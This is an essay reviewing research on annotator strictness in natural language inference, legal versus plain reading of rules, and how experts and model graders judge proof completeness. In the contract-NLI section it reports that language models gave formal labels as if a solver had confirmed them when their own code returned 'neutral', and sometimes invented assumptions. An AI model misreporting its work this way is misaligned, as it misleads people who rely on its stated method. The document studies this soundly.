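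An experiment by Kalouli and colleagues fits this simple model well. They took 100 MNLI pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed and asked ten crowdworkers per pair for two labels, one "as a judge in court" and one "as a person on the street". After they excluded workers who failed a check, the majority label changed from neutral as a judge to entailment as a person on the street on 38 pairs and stayed the same on 45. The rest were mostly ties, but two changed from neutral to contradiction. No majority label changed from entailment or contradiction as a judge to something else as a person on the street. This is what we would expect if workers thought each hypothesis was equally likely in both roles and only lowered their threshold as a person on the street.

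The threshold model fails for some SICK pairs. In one, the premise is that a girl is eating a cupcake and the hypothesis is that a woman is eating one. The researchers' logical label is entailment, because they take the dictionary meaning of "woman" to cover girls, but by common sense a girl is a child and not a woman. Among the 11 practice pairs about gender or age that received two labels, the most common combination was entailment under logic and contradiction under common sense. Changing the threshold can't turn a certain entailment into a contradiction. The annotator has changed what a word means, which again looks more like ambiguity than strictness. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Kalouli and colleagues make. An estimate of likelihood is incomplete without a threshold, but they haven't shown that the clash explains disagreement better than uncertainty does.

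The same experiment is good evidence that instructions can change how strict people are, since each worker gave both labels. The effect may be exaggerated, because asking someone to answer in two roles suggests that the answers should differ, and no comparison group gave two labels without the roles. The experiment also doesn't show that people who choose neutral under ordinary instructions are thinking like judges. In one ChaosNLI item, the premise is that most of the magazine *Slate* won't be published next week, the last of its summer weeks off, and the hypothesis is that *Slate* won't be published much this summer. Of the annotators, 62 chose entailment and 31 chose neutral. Kalouli and colleagues read this as a loose group and a strict group, which is plausible, but the two labels came from different people, and nobody asked them what standard they used.

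### Following the same people across items

Finding out whether annotators have their own standards of strictness requires following the same people over many items. VariErr allows this because the same four people labelled the whole dataset. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, calculated kappa for each pair of these annotators and got values from 0.31 to 0.41. Hong and colleagues report that the annotators also differed in how often they chose neutral, which made up 44% of one annotator's labels and 52%, 56% and 59% of the others'.

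The range is wider in LiveNLI, a set of 122 MNLI items with crowdworkers' labels and explanations. Hong and colleagues compared the four workers with the most items in common (115). Neutral made up 26% of one worker's labels and 52% of another's. They saw the same texts, so the difference must come largely from the workers themselves. This would be expected if some people need much more evidence than others before they choose entailment or contradiction. But eight people are too few to show how much annotators vary in general, and someone who misunderstands what "neutral" means could also have an unusual rate.

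Background knowledge can make annotators more lenient by filling gaps in the text, or stricter by suggesting counterexamples. In LiveNLI, 54% of the explanations from the worker with the fewest neutral labels drew on world knowledge. But in VariErr, the annotator with the most neutral labels also gave the most explanations of this kind (30%). In one VariErr item, the premise calls a man "a bad lot" and the hypothesis calls him dishonest. An annotator who knows that bad people can still be honest has a reason to choose neutral.

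Chen and colleagues also tested whether a program could recognise the four VariErr annotators from their work. They used a language model to turn each label and its explanation into a list of numbers, r, and did the same with the premise and hypothesis to get q. They then removed the part of r that simply reflected the topic of the item:

r − (r · q)q

r and q are scaled to length 1, and r · q measures how closely their directions match. A simple classifier was trained to match the results to annotators on half the items and tested on the other half. It identified the right annotator 57.3% of the time from one annotation, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of fifty annotations by the same person. Averaging helps because the items are about different things, so their content tends to cancel out while a person's habits remain.

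This is strong evidence that annotators have stable habits, but the classifier saw the labels and explanations together, so its accuracy doesn't measure strictness alone. One annotator wrote very short explanations such as "Irrelevant" or "No info about the murder", while another wrote the longest ones on average. Either habit would help identify someone who was no stricter than the rest. Chen and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length, punctuation, hedging and similar features, and the classifier still identified the annotator 98% of the time from averages of twenty annotations. But this adjustment removes only what a linear formula can predict from those features, and people can also have favourite words and phrases. The researchers interpret the result as reflecting a mixture of how annotators reason and how they write.

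The paper's appendix contains profiles that describe how strict each annotator is, but language models wrote them from samples of 50 annotations. Llama 3.2 called the fourth annotator lenient, while Qwen3 called the same person very strict. Qwen3 described all four as strict, so its profiles don't help tell them apart. The label rates are better evidence, and they suggest that the fourth annotator, who chose neutral least often, was the most willing to commit to a label other than neutral.

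### How much depends on the sentence

Logical words such as "not" and "most" explain little of the disagreement in ChaosNLI. Choi found more disagreement on the 555 hypotheses that contained such words than on the 2,558 that didn't, but the difference was small (Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.284 in size). If one picks a hypothesis at random from each group, the one with the logical word has the more divided labels about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. Even that figure may be too high, because Choi checked the program that had sorted the hypotheses and estimated that about 11% of those it put in the logical-word group didn't belong there. In the worst case, errors at that rate could make the difference negligible.

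These words are weak predictors of disagreement on individual items. Given one item with above-median disagreement and one with below-median disagreement, a model using only the logical features would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Logical words don't explain all the variation in how divided annotators are from item to item. Most of the rest probably comes from other properties of the items, such as how much background knowledge they call for, rather than from annotators' personal standards. Each ChaosNLI item has 100 labels, so a few unusually strict people can't do much to make one item more divided than another. Choi had no data on individual annotators and couldn't measure their share of the variation, so the result is compatible with stable personal differences.

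The explanations also give some support to the idea that people notice the same gap and differ over whether to accept it. In LiveNLI, 62% of pairs of explanations used the same kind of reasoning when all four workers chose the same label, and 54% still did when the workers' labels covered all three options. In VariErr the drop was larger, from 76% to 50%. However, Hong and colleagues used broad categories, so two explanations in the same category may still make different points.

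Even an annotator who is strict on average can be lenient on a particular item. One premise in both datasets gives a phone number for a lawyer, Henry R. Wray, with the area code 202. The hypothesis is that he can be reached at the same number with the area code 555. Strictly, this is neutral, because he might have two numbers. All four VariErr annotators chose contradiction. The one who chose neutral most often overall explained that the number was wrong. A LiveNLI worker considered that Wray might have several numbers, but thought it more likely that he had only one and also chose contradiction.

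## How does a legal reading differ from a plain reading and from formal logic?

Kalouli and colleagues treated judges as strict readers, and so did their crowdworkers, but the crowdworkers were only imagining how a judge reads. A lawyer normally agrees with the plain reader, not the logician, about the badge rule. Several surveys have since compared how people with and without legal training read other rules.

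### Which canons ordinary readers follow

Courts often justify canons of interpretation as descriptions of how people ordinarily understand language. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse tested this claim in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022). They recruited 4,500 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 4,430 who passed their checks. Participants read short fragments of a law, a company rule or a rule containing invented words, and chose each fragment's meaning from a list. The main analysis used only each person's first answer, so that earlier questions couldn't influence it.

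People followed many of the canons, although most had presumably never studied them. They read a ban on setting off "a rocket" as covering several rockets, "may" as giving permission, and "shall" as imposing a duty. They also used specific words to narrow a general one. When a law mentioned "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages", 70% thought it covered only alcoholic drinks. When a law mentioned "records, documents, or tangible objects", 62% limited the objects to things like records or documents. This rose to 78% when the law was about erasing writing from them.

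Here lawyers and plain readers are both less literal than a logician who gives each word its dictionary meaning. Orange juice is a beverage, so the logician would conclude that the law covers it, but most other people would not. Tobia and colleagues call the general pattern anti-literalism.

Other canons matched participants' readings poorly. Under the rule of the last antecedent, a phrase at the end of a list applies only to the last item. But when a law let people "park cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends", most participants applied "on weekends" to all three vehicles. Courts also presume that "include" introduces examples, not a complete list. But when a law stated that "motor vehicle" shall include four kinds of vehicle, participants tended to read the list as complete.

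Participants also gave little support to *expressio unius*, the canon that a lawyer would apply to the badge rule. They read that no one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats, and that Jim enters with a pet rabbit. The canon implies that rabbits are allowed because the rule doesn't list them. Only 52% chose this reading when the rule was a law, and 36% when it was a company rule. The others thought the rule also banned some unlisted things, such as a rabbit.

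This seems to conflict with Chen's finding that the canon influences ordinary readers, and with the plain reading of the badge rule. But the canon keeps out visitors without badges in one example and lets in rabbits in the other. A reader who thinks about the purpose of each rule may well exclude both, since the office wants to control who enters and the restaurant probably doesn't want animals. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also didn't let participants give the logician's answer, that a ban on dogs and cats doesn't settle whether rabbits are allowed. A list of forbidden topics for an AI system likewise leaves open whether unlisted topics are allowed.

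Tobia and colleagues also gave the legal version to 122 law students who were about to start or had just started a course on legislation. The students' answers were similar, though they paid more attention to commas and more often took "her" to cover everyone. Tobia and colleagues write that the students accepted *expressio unius*, but mark that result as unclear in their summary table. Nearly all the students were in their first year, so their answers are better evidence about educated readers than about lawyers.

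### Are lawyers stricter readers?

*When Lawyers Are More Logical Than Ordinary Speakers* (Domaneschi, Poggi and Marocchini, 2022) compared 137 Italian law graduates, most of them practising attorneys, with 106 graduates in other subjects. Participants read twelve sentences presented as law and twelve presented as conversation. Some rated the implied meanings and others the literal ones. In one legal example, the law punishes anyone who uses a firearm in a violent crime. Most people would take this to mean using the gun to commit the crime, which is the implied meaning. The literal meaning also covers someone who uses a gun in some unrelated way while committing the crime.

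The law graduates were no more cautious than the others about implied meaning in legal texts. They were more cautious about it in ordinary conversation, which the researchers hadn't expected. This was a pilot study, and it may have missed a real difference in how the groups read legal texts. If the result holds up, lawyers who label a chatbot's everyday answers could be stricter than other annotators, even though both groups would read a statute in much the same way.

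Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, provides much more data, drawn from 180 real disputes. In each, a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and relied on one canon or other interpretive tool where a rival one supported the opposite reading. The participants, 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers, each answered yes-or-no questions about eight of the disputes. For example, one law made it unlawful to let any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land, and participants had to say whether it prohibited letting a turkey do so.

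Most lawyers and most non-lawyers gave the same answer in 146 of the 180 disputes (81%). On average, 77.3% of lawyers and 74.7% of non-lawyers agreed with the majority of their own group. The groups differed most when a judge had treated "may" as imposing a duty or "shall" as giving permission. Their majorities disagreed in six of those ten disputes. Lawyers were also more united when the judge had kept the two words distinct, with 94% agreeing on average, compared with 83% of non-lawyers. Lawyers learn a convention about these words, which seems to affect their reading more than any general strictness does.

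*Expressio unius* got much more support here than in the restaurant example. In disputes where the judge had relied on it, an average of 84% of lawyers and 82% of non-lawyers agreed with the judge. One reason may be that judges use the canon mainly where it fits. The questions also differed. Someone can deny that this particular law makes it unlawful to let a turkey loose without believing that turkeys are allowed, since another law might forbid it. A logician could give that answer too. In the restaurant question, following the canon meant making the much stronger claim that there was no other prohibition.

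Individuals can also disagree often even when the groups agree closely. If 75% of readers choose one answer, two readers picked at random will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Non-lawyers were still 86.5% sure of their answers on average, and lawyers 89.4%. All the texts came from cases where a judge had called the meaning plain, so agreement may be lower on texts that courts find ambiguous.

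Lawyers were poor at predicting what non-lawyers would say. In disputes with a clear majority, they predicted the non-lawyers' majority answer in 56% of trials, compared with 66.7% for non-lawyers predicting each other. Lawyers would probably have done better by assuming that other people agreed with them, because the two groups' answers were so similar. Labels may therefore get worse if lawyers are told to answer as an ordinary reader. Asking a language model instead is also risky. GPT-4 predicted the majority answer 79% of the time, but Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting from the bench* that small differences in the wording of a question could change the verdicts of 15 models on insurance disputes.

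Some evidence suggests that lawyers are stricter in another sense. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022) reports an experiment in 15 countries about rules whose wording and purpose conflict. Most people went by the wording, and legal experts did so more than others because they were more willing to set aside their view of whether the act was morally wrong. This is compatible with the Italian study, since a lawyer can accept everything a rule implies and still refuse to stretch the rule just to cover a bad act.

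The same research found that people relied more on the literal wording when they had a reason to match a partner's answer but could not communicate with them. Annotation projects that reward agreement between annotators could have a similar effect, though the experiment did not involve labelling AI outputs.

*Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* reports that people often assume that terms in a law have technical legal meanings. A plain reader of a law may therefore defer to a lawyer's reading when deciding what follows from it.

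### Law students who disagree with each other

Legal training doesn't give everyone the same standard. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) asked five law students in Quebec whether 297 passages from French-language insurance forms kept their legal meaning after a language model simplified them. Small changes of wording can matter. In Quebec law, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" can widen a clause.

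The students scored each simplification from 1 to 10. They first decided whether it was accurate (7–10), imprecise (2–6) or completely off track (1), then took off a point from the top of that range for each error, such as an omission or an invented fact. Despite this procedure, they agreed on only 26% of scores, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, close to chance. Three of the students gave similar scores and often awarded a 10. The other two agreed more with each other and gave more 1s.

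Beauchemin and colleagues describe these two students as stricter in their initial reading, and suggest that the annotators' legal knowledge may have led them to imagine different contexts and case law for the isolated clauses. If so, expertise can add to disagreement by giving people more ways to fill in missing context.

The researchers averaged the five scores to get the final label. Suppose three students give a simplification 10 and two give it 1. The average is 6.4, which suggests a somewhat imprecise text, although three students found it accurate and two found it completely wrong. A reward model for legal answers would have the same problem if trained on scores like these.

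### Contract clauses under a logician's definition

Most of these studies compare legal reading with plain reading. To compare it with formal validity, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabelled part of ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs contract text with a hypothesis about what the contract requires or allows. They regard the original labels as a record of how people interpret contracts, and replaced them with labels based on this definition:

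- H is entailed by P if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable.
- H is contradicted by P if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.
- H is neutral in every other case.

P is the premise, H is the hypothesis, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A statement is unsatisfiable if nothing could make it true, so this definition of entailment amounts to formal validity.

| Original label | New label | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 71 |
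| Contradiction | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 1 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 1 |

The researchers write that they relabelled 400 examples, but the totals in their table add up to 500. A percentage they report also supports 500. They later added examples labelled entailment or contradiction, bringing the dataset to 610, and report that the most common label then made up 48% of it. The table lists 295 neutral examples, which is 48% of 610.

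If the total is 500, 109 labels changed, or about 22%. Working backwards from the table gives 210 original entailments, about a third of which became neutral. In those cases, someone interpreting the contract accepted the inference, but the researchers thought it needed an unstated assumption.

A stricter standard should turn entailments and contradictions into neutrals, so it can't explain the 18 labels that changed from neutral or the two that switched between entailment and contradiction. Those 20 changes may correct old mistakes or reflect different interpretations of difficult sentences. Some of the 89 changes to neutral could have the same causes. To separate those causes from the effect of the stricter standard, the researchers would have needed a second group to relabel the items under the original standard.

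Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.627, and a logician settled the rest. That kappa is almost the same as the 0.635 Kalouli and colleagues reached on their hand-made logical labels, and barely above the 0.6 PASCAL reported for a plain-reading definition in 2005. The tasks differ, but there is little sign that a formal definition makes people agree much more. The definition is exact only after someone has translated the English into logic, and the annotators still had to decide what each sentence meant. They mostly disagreed over whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral.

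Their guidelines let annotators accept a hypothesis only if it needed no assumptions beyond the premise, but a checklist also allowed "reasonable implications from the premise". A plain reader could accept many of the disputed inferences under that phrase.

### What the strict labels still assume

In one example, a contract's undertakings cover all disclosed information, in whatever "way or form" it is disclosed or recorded. The hypothesis is that Confidential Information may include verbally conveyed information. A plain reader would accept this immediately, and a lawyer would probably think the clause was written to cover such cases. Wang and colleagues label the hypothesis neutral, because the text doesn't state that conveying something verbally is a way of disclosing it.

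That is the bridging assumption: if someone conveys information verbally, they disclose it. It resembles the premise that makes the "cousin" inference formally valid, since it mostly spells out what a word means. But the hypothesis needs another assumption too. The clause is about the information that the undertakings cover, while the hypothesis is about Confidential Information, which contracts usually define. With both assumptions, the argument runs:

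1. If information is conveyed verbally, it is disclosed. (assumption)
2. If information is disclosed, the undertakings cover it. (the clause)
3. If the undertakings cover information, it is Confidential Information. (assumption)
4. So if information is conveyed verbally, it is Confidential Information.

The researchers also wrote a version of the hypothesis that they considered entailed, "Confidential Information may include recorded information". This version doesn't need the assumption about speech, but it still needs the one linking covered information to Confidential Information. The annotators seem to have made that second assumption without noticing, or to have treated it as obvious from the contract.

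The paper's main example of a contradiction also depends on an unstated rule. The premise requires the recipient, on request or if either party drops the business, to return all tangible information and confirm that it has destroyed all information held electronically. The hypothesis is that the recipient may retain some Confidential Information even after the return or destruction. Any lawyer would see a conflict between these, but the conflict depends on the rule that a duty to return something rules out permission to keep it, which isn't part of the definition of unsatisfiability.

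Let D(x) mean that the recipient must return or destroy x, and K(x) that the recipient may keep x. If D and K are simply two separate properties, both can be true of the same document, so P ∧ H is satisfiable and the correct label is neutral. To get a contradiction, one has to add:

for every x, if D(x), then not K(x)

Standard deontic logic, which deals with duties and permissions, has a rule for this, but ordinary first-order logic, which Wang and colleagues use, doesn't. The rule could reasonably be treated as part of what "must" and "may" mean, but then it's hard to see why the meaning of "disclose" shouldn't also count in the verbal example. Even with the rule, a gap remains, because information that an employee remembers is neither tangible nor held electronically.

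Wang and colleagues suggest deontic logic as future work because it would capture distinctions that first-order logic loses. Their current labels show the effect of rejecting many bridging assumptions, including those about facts and some word meanings, while keeping a basic legal assumption about duties.

Adding that rule would create another problem, because lawyers allow for exceptions. Suppose a later clause lets the recipient keep one copy for its records. A lawyer would treat this as an exception to the duty to return everything. If a logician simply adds the clause to the formulas, the recipient must return the copy and may keep it, which the rule forbids. The contract is then contradictory, so every statement formally follows from it. To avoid this, the logician has to write the exception into the original duty, which means interpreting the contract as a lawyer would before applying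 logic.

### Formal verdicts with and without a solver

Wang and colleagues used their labels to test five language models, the most recent of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models first labelled each item directly. They also translated the premise and hypothesis into logical formulas, adding any assumptions they treated as required by the contract. Each translated item then got two more labels, one from the model, which was supposed to reason formally about the translation, and one from Z3, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together.

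| Model | Labels directly | Labels from its own formulas | Z3 labels from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The figures are the share of items labelled correctly. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

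When the models answered directly, all five labeled too many items as entailments. Qwen called neutral items entailments in 25.9% of all cases and made the opposite mistake in only 1.3%. The solver erred mostly in the other direction. With DeepSeek's formulas, it called entailments neutral in 21.5% of cases and neutral items entailments in 1.1%. The pattern was the same for the other models, although for Claude and Llama the detailed error figures don't add up to the overall error rates.

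The solver's logic was sound, but it can use only what is in the formulas, so it returns "neutral" when a model leaves out an assumption that the annotators took for granted. Much of its low accuracy also came from broken code. After three attempts at repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's outputs and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid, compared with none of Claude's. Models sometimes also invented assumptions. In one case about returning materials, a model added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract, and the researchers considered these rules unsupported by the text.

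The models' own formal labels often didn't come from formal reasoning. A model would report entailment or contradiction as if it had run the solver, but its code returned "neutral" when run. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid outputs are excluded. The paper doesn't describe giving the models a way to run code at this stage, so their only honest response may have been to say they couldn't do what the prompt asked.

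A label obtained this way may still be correct. Claude's own labels were more accurate than the solver's, probably in part because Claude made some of the same assumptions as the annotators. But anyone who relies on the label will think it meets the logician's standard when it may rest on a plain reading.

Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find missing assumptions and letting lawyers decide whether to accept them. When the solver returns "neutral", it would search for the smallest set of added statements that would change the label. In the verbal example, a lawyer might have to decide whether conveying information verbally counts as disclosing it. The team hasn't yet tested this with lawyers.

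## How complete must a proof be before experts and model graders accept it?

Mathematicians should be the experts most likely to share a strict standard of inference, since in principle they use formal validity. On the most rigorous definition, a proof is a list of statements that begins with axioms, adds each new statement by a fixed rule of deduction and ends with the theorem. But few published proofs come close to this, as Weber noted in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* (2015). Mathematicians leave out steps that they trust a competent reader to supply, so whether a proof seems complete depends partly on the reader.

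### Steps the reader supplies

One well-known proof shows that no finite list can contain every prime number. If N is 1 more than the product of all the primes on the list, then dividing N by any of them leaves a remainder of 1, so N must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The last step relies on an unstated fact, that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Hardly any mathematician would object to the omission, but a lecturer whose students haven't yet proved that fact might take off a mark.

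The missing fact is a bridging assumption. In everyday reading, such assumptions can be wrong, as when someone assumes that a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, but a step omitted from a correct proof can itself be proved. Two mathematicians can therefore agree that a theorem follows from the axioms and still disagree about whether a particular text proves it.

Authors often leave such gaps on purpose. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds are published. Some philosophers have tried to define an acceptable proof by its effect on readers. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro (2023) discusses the idea that a proof should be transferable, meaning that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only the proof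 and what they already know. Like Korman and colleagues' definition of entailment, this standard requires someone to decide which readers count.

Even experts don't always expect to fill every gap in a proof. Weber asked mathematicians to imagine finding an old conjecture in their own field and hearing from a respected colleague that Smith had proved it. On average, they thought it 78% likely that they could fill any gap in Smith's proof. Only 13% were certain they could, and 14% put their chances at 50% or lower.

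What mathematicians expect a proof to contain also depends on who they think wrote it. Davies (2021) found this when nine mathematicians judged six arguments typical of an introductory course, some attributed to fellow mathematicians and some to undergraduates. This makes sense because a colleague who skips a step probably knows how to fill it in, while a student may not. It's less clear which assumption a grader should make about a proof written by an AI model.

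### How far mathematicians agree

Weber quotes several writers who marvel at how well mathematicians agree on whether an argument is a proof. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues tested this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013) by asking 109 research mathematicians whether one purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

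The researchers then showed participants who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most didn't change their minds. They seem to have understood the objection and thought it didn't matter. If they had overlooked a flaw, many should have withdrawn their verdict, as the VariErr annotators sometimes did.

Given these results, a project that collects labels on proofs may accept more of them if it recruits more applied mathematicians, even if the proofs are no better. If it gives more weight to confident graders, it will probably favour graders who reject proofs. They may be more confident simply because they can point to a particular fault, whereas someone who accepts a proof has only failed to find a serious one.

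Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, read this as a claim that there is probably no objective standard of proof, and argued that their data don't support it. His objection is reasonable, because some of the 109 mathematicians in the study could have been wrong about an objective standard. But their labels would still reflect different standards in practice, which is what matters for training and grading.

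Judgments of a single argument also can't show how common such disagreements are. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. Two were typical textbook proofs, one was purely visual, one used a computer and one offered only examples as evidence. According to the summary in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted the computer-assisted argument and 39% the visual one. More than 98% accepted each textbook proof, and more than 98% rejected the argument from examples.

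Weber's talk includes both disputed and undisputed arguments. In one, from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, the whole proof of a formula for π is a command telling the program Mathematica to simplify the sum. Readers have to assume that Mathematica is reliable and can't easily check the missing steps by hand. In another, a student notes that the squares of 1, 3 and 5 are odd and is convinced that the pattern will continue. Weber suggests that proof is a cluster concept, a category with several typical features but no single essential one. A typical proof is convincing, deductive and understandable, lets readers fill in every gap, uses accepted kinds of inference and has the approval of other mathematicians. Arguments with only some of these features cause disagreement. Participants in Weber and Czocher's study seemed aware of this, since they viewed the visual and computer-assisted proofs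 as atypical and knew that many colleagues might disagree with their judgments.

Together, the two studies suggest that mathematicians largely agree about which standard methods count as proof but can still disagree about a particular argument, even an elementary one. The near-unanimous verdicts on textbook proofs may also be weak evidence of how much detail a proof needs. In the survey of 108 mathematicians that Weber described in 2015, which used similar materials, he told participants to assume that every statement was true and to judge only the type of reasoning. If Weber and Czocher did the same, their participants had little reason to consider whether a step needed more explanation. A more direct test would be to remove steps from one proof until readers rejected it.

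Agreement on a general definition of proof doesn't settle this either, because a definition such as "each step follows logically from earlier ones" doesn't specify how large a step can be. Mathematicians do broadly agree on what makes a good description of proof. Davies and colleagues collected 175 short explanations of what mathematicians mean by proof, asked 29 mathematicians to choose repeatedly between two of them, and turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. When they split the judges into two random groups, the groups' scores had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for judges who hadn't studied mathematics beyond the age of 16.

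### A pass mark that separates omissions from errors

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, compared human and model graders on proofs written by AI. They took 272 problems from ten fields at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level, reworded them, and had five models attempt each one. The solvers included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the resulting proofs. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The experts could give six scores:

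| Score | General description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No errors, and everything that isn't common knowledge is proved | Pass |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a fact left unexplained | Pass |
| 0.75 | One small error that doesn't spread | Fail |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or one that affects later steps | Fail |
| 0.25 | Severe problems throughout | Fail |
| 0 | No relevant proof | Fail |

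The pass mark therefore depends on whether a flaw is an omission or an error, which can be hard to decide. In one problem, some of n points are joined by lines, and two joined points are called neighbours. Any set of exactly n/2 points has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, where α is a positive constant. Each of k sets, W₁ to Wₖ, contains at least (1 − α)n of the points. The task is to show that one can choose a point from each set in turn so that each chosen point is a neighbour of the next.

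The standard proof keeps track of which points are reachable. Let U₁ be W₁, and let Uᵢ₊₁ be the neighbours of Uᵢ that lie in Wᵢ₊₁. If two sets contain a and b of the n points, they have at least a + b − n points in common. So if Uᵢ has at least n/2 points,

|Uᵢ₊₁| ≥ (n/2 + αn) + (1 − α)n − n = n/2

The reachable set is therefore never empty, and a suitable path exists.

This version leaves out several details, such as tracing the path back from a point in the last set. Under the rubric the experts used, a proof with that omission still gets at least 0.9 and passes. The argument also applies the neighbour rule to Uᵢ, which may have more than n/2 points, although the problem states the rule only for sets of exactly n/2. This is easy to repair, because a larger set has all the neighbours of any n/2 of its points. The rubric gives 0.9 if the author clearly intended this step, but 0.75 if the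 author seems to think the rule as stated covers larger sets. Two proofs with nearly the same wording could therefore get different results, depending on what a grader thinks their authors understood.

### What the model graders passed

Seven models also graded the proofs. The results for three of them show how much they differed:

| Grader | Proofs passed | Share of the proofs failed by experts that it passed |
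|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancelled out. Out of every 100 proofs, the experts passed about 68. DeepSeek failed about 8 of those (12.3%) and passed about 13 of the 32 that the experts had failed. Its pass rate was therefore about 72%, although it disagreed with the experts on about 21 proofs. Those disagreements matter when a judge is used to filter training data, because it would keep some flawed proofs and discard some sound ones.

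Gonzalez and colleagues also list DeepSeek-V3 among the judges that inflate scores, by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can be consistent with its pass rate, because 0.20 is probably its worst result in a single field. The matching figures for Llama (0.36) and Qwen 2.5 Max (0.30) are averages for combinatorics alone, and DeepSeek's scores in complex analysis were too low. Average scores can also rise without the pass rate rising. If a judge gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0.25, the average goes up, but the proof still fails.

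Some of the inflation was unrelated to how many steps a proof should include. When a solver returned only an error message, the experts gave it 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes gave 0.25 or 0.5, partly for restating the problem. In one analysis problem, it correctly explained why a proof couldn't work and still gave it 0.5. The judges normally had to return a score before writing any justification. In extra runs where they could write out an analysis, they still often gave generous scores after identifying serious flaws. These judges are about a year old, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

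### Lenient in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

Gonzalez and colleagues measured each judge's bias in a field by subtracting the experts' average score from the judge's. Several judges were much too lenient in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections of objects. In complex analysis, which extends calculus to complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3's average score was 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's was 0.15 below.

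The researchers' explanation for complex analysis is that experts accept proofs that omit steps the model judges require. The standard way to solve many integrals in this field is to close the path of integration into a loop with a large arc, evaluate the integral around the loop, and show that the arc's contribution goes to zero as the arc grows. A specialist may not need that last step written out for an ordinary integral, but a model that checks for each step would mark down a proof that omits it.

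Proofs in combinatorics often require a new construction, such as a way of pairing up two collections, and there may be no standard pattern to follow. A proof can use the right vocabulary and layout even though its construction doesn't work. Gonzalez and colleagues think that lenient judges reward this appearance of rigour. Their evidence is that Llama and Qwen tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.157 and 0.169, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. These correlations are weak, so notation can explain only a little of the inflated scores.

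The difference between fields could also have a simpler cause. The solvers did close to perfectly in complex analysis but badly in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 27.3% of the time and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 9.1%. A judge's errors will mostly be too generous when most proofs deserve a low score and too harsh when most deserve full marks. A judge that gave every proof 0.8 without reading it would look lenient in combinatorics and harsh in complex analysis. Measuring how much omitted steps matter would require comparing proofs of equal quality in the two fields.

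Experts were sometimes stricter than model graders about omissions. One graph theory problem involved constructing the dual of a plane graph, roughly a second network with a point for each region of the first. This works as required only if the original graph is connected. A human expert gave 0.5 to a proof that never stated this assumption, but a Claude judge gave it 0.9 and praised its structure. A reader can't fill the gap by proving that the graph is connected, because the problem doesn't guarantee it. Experts also deducted between 0.5 and 0.75 when a solver used an advanced theorem to avoid the main part of a problem. They seem to have tolerated the omission of routine steps, but not of steps the problem was testing.

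### Giving the judges a stricter rubric

Gonzalez and colleagues gave the judges an expert rubric, which allows steps that are trivial to a specialist, and a course-specific rubric, which simulates undergraduate grading. The course-specific rubric therefore requires textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations, and penalises advanced theorems used without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both rubrics, and human experts revised them.

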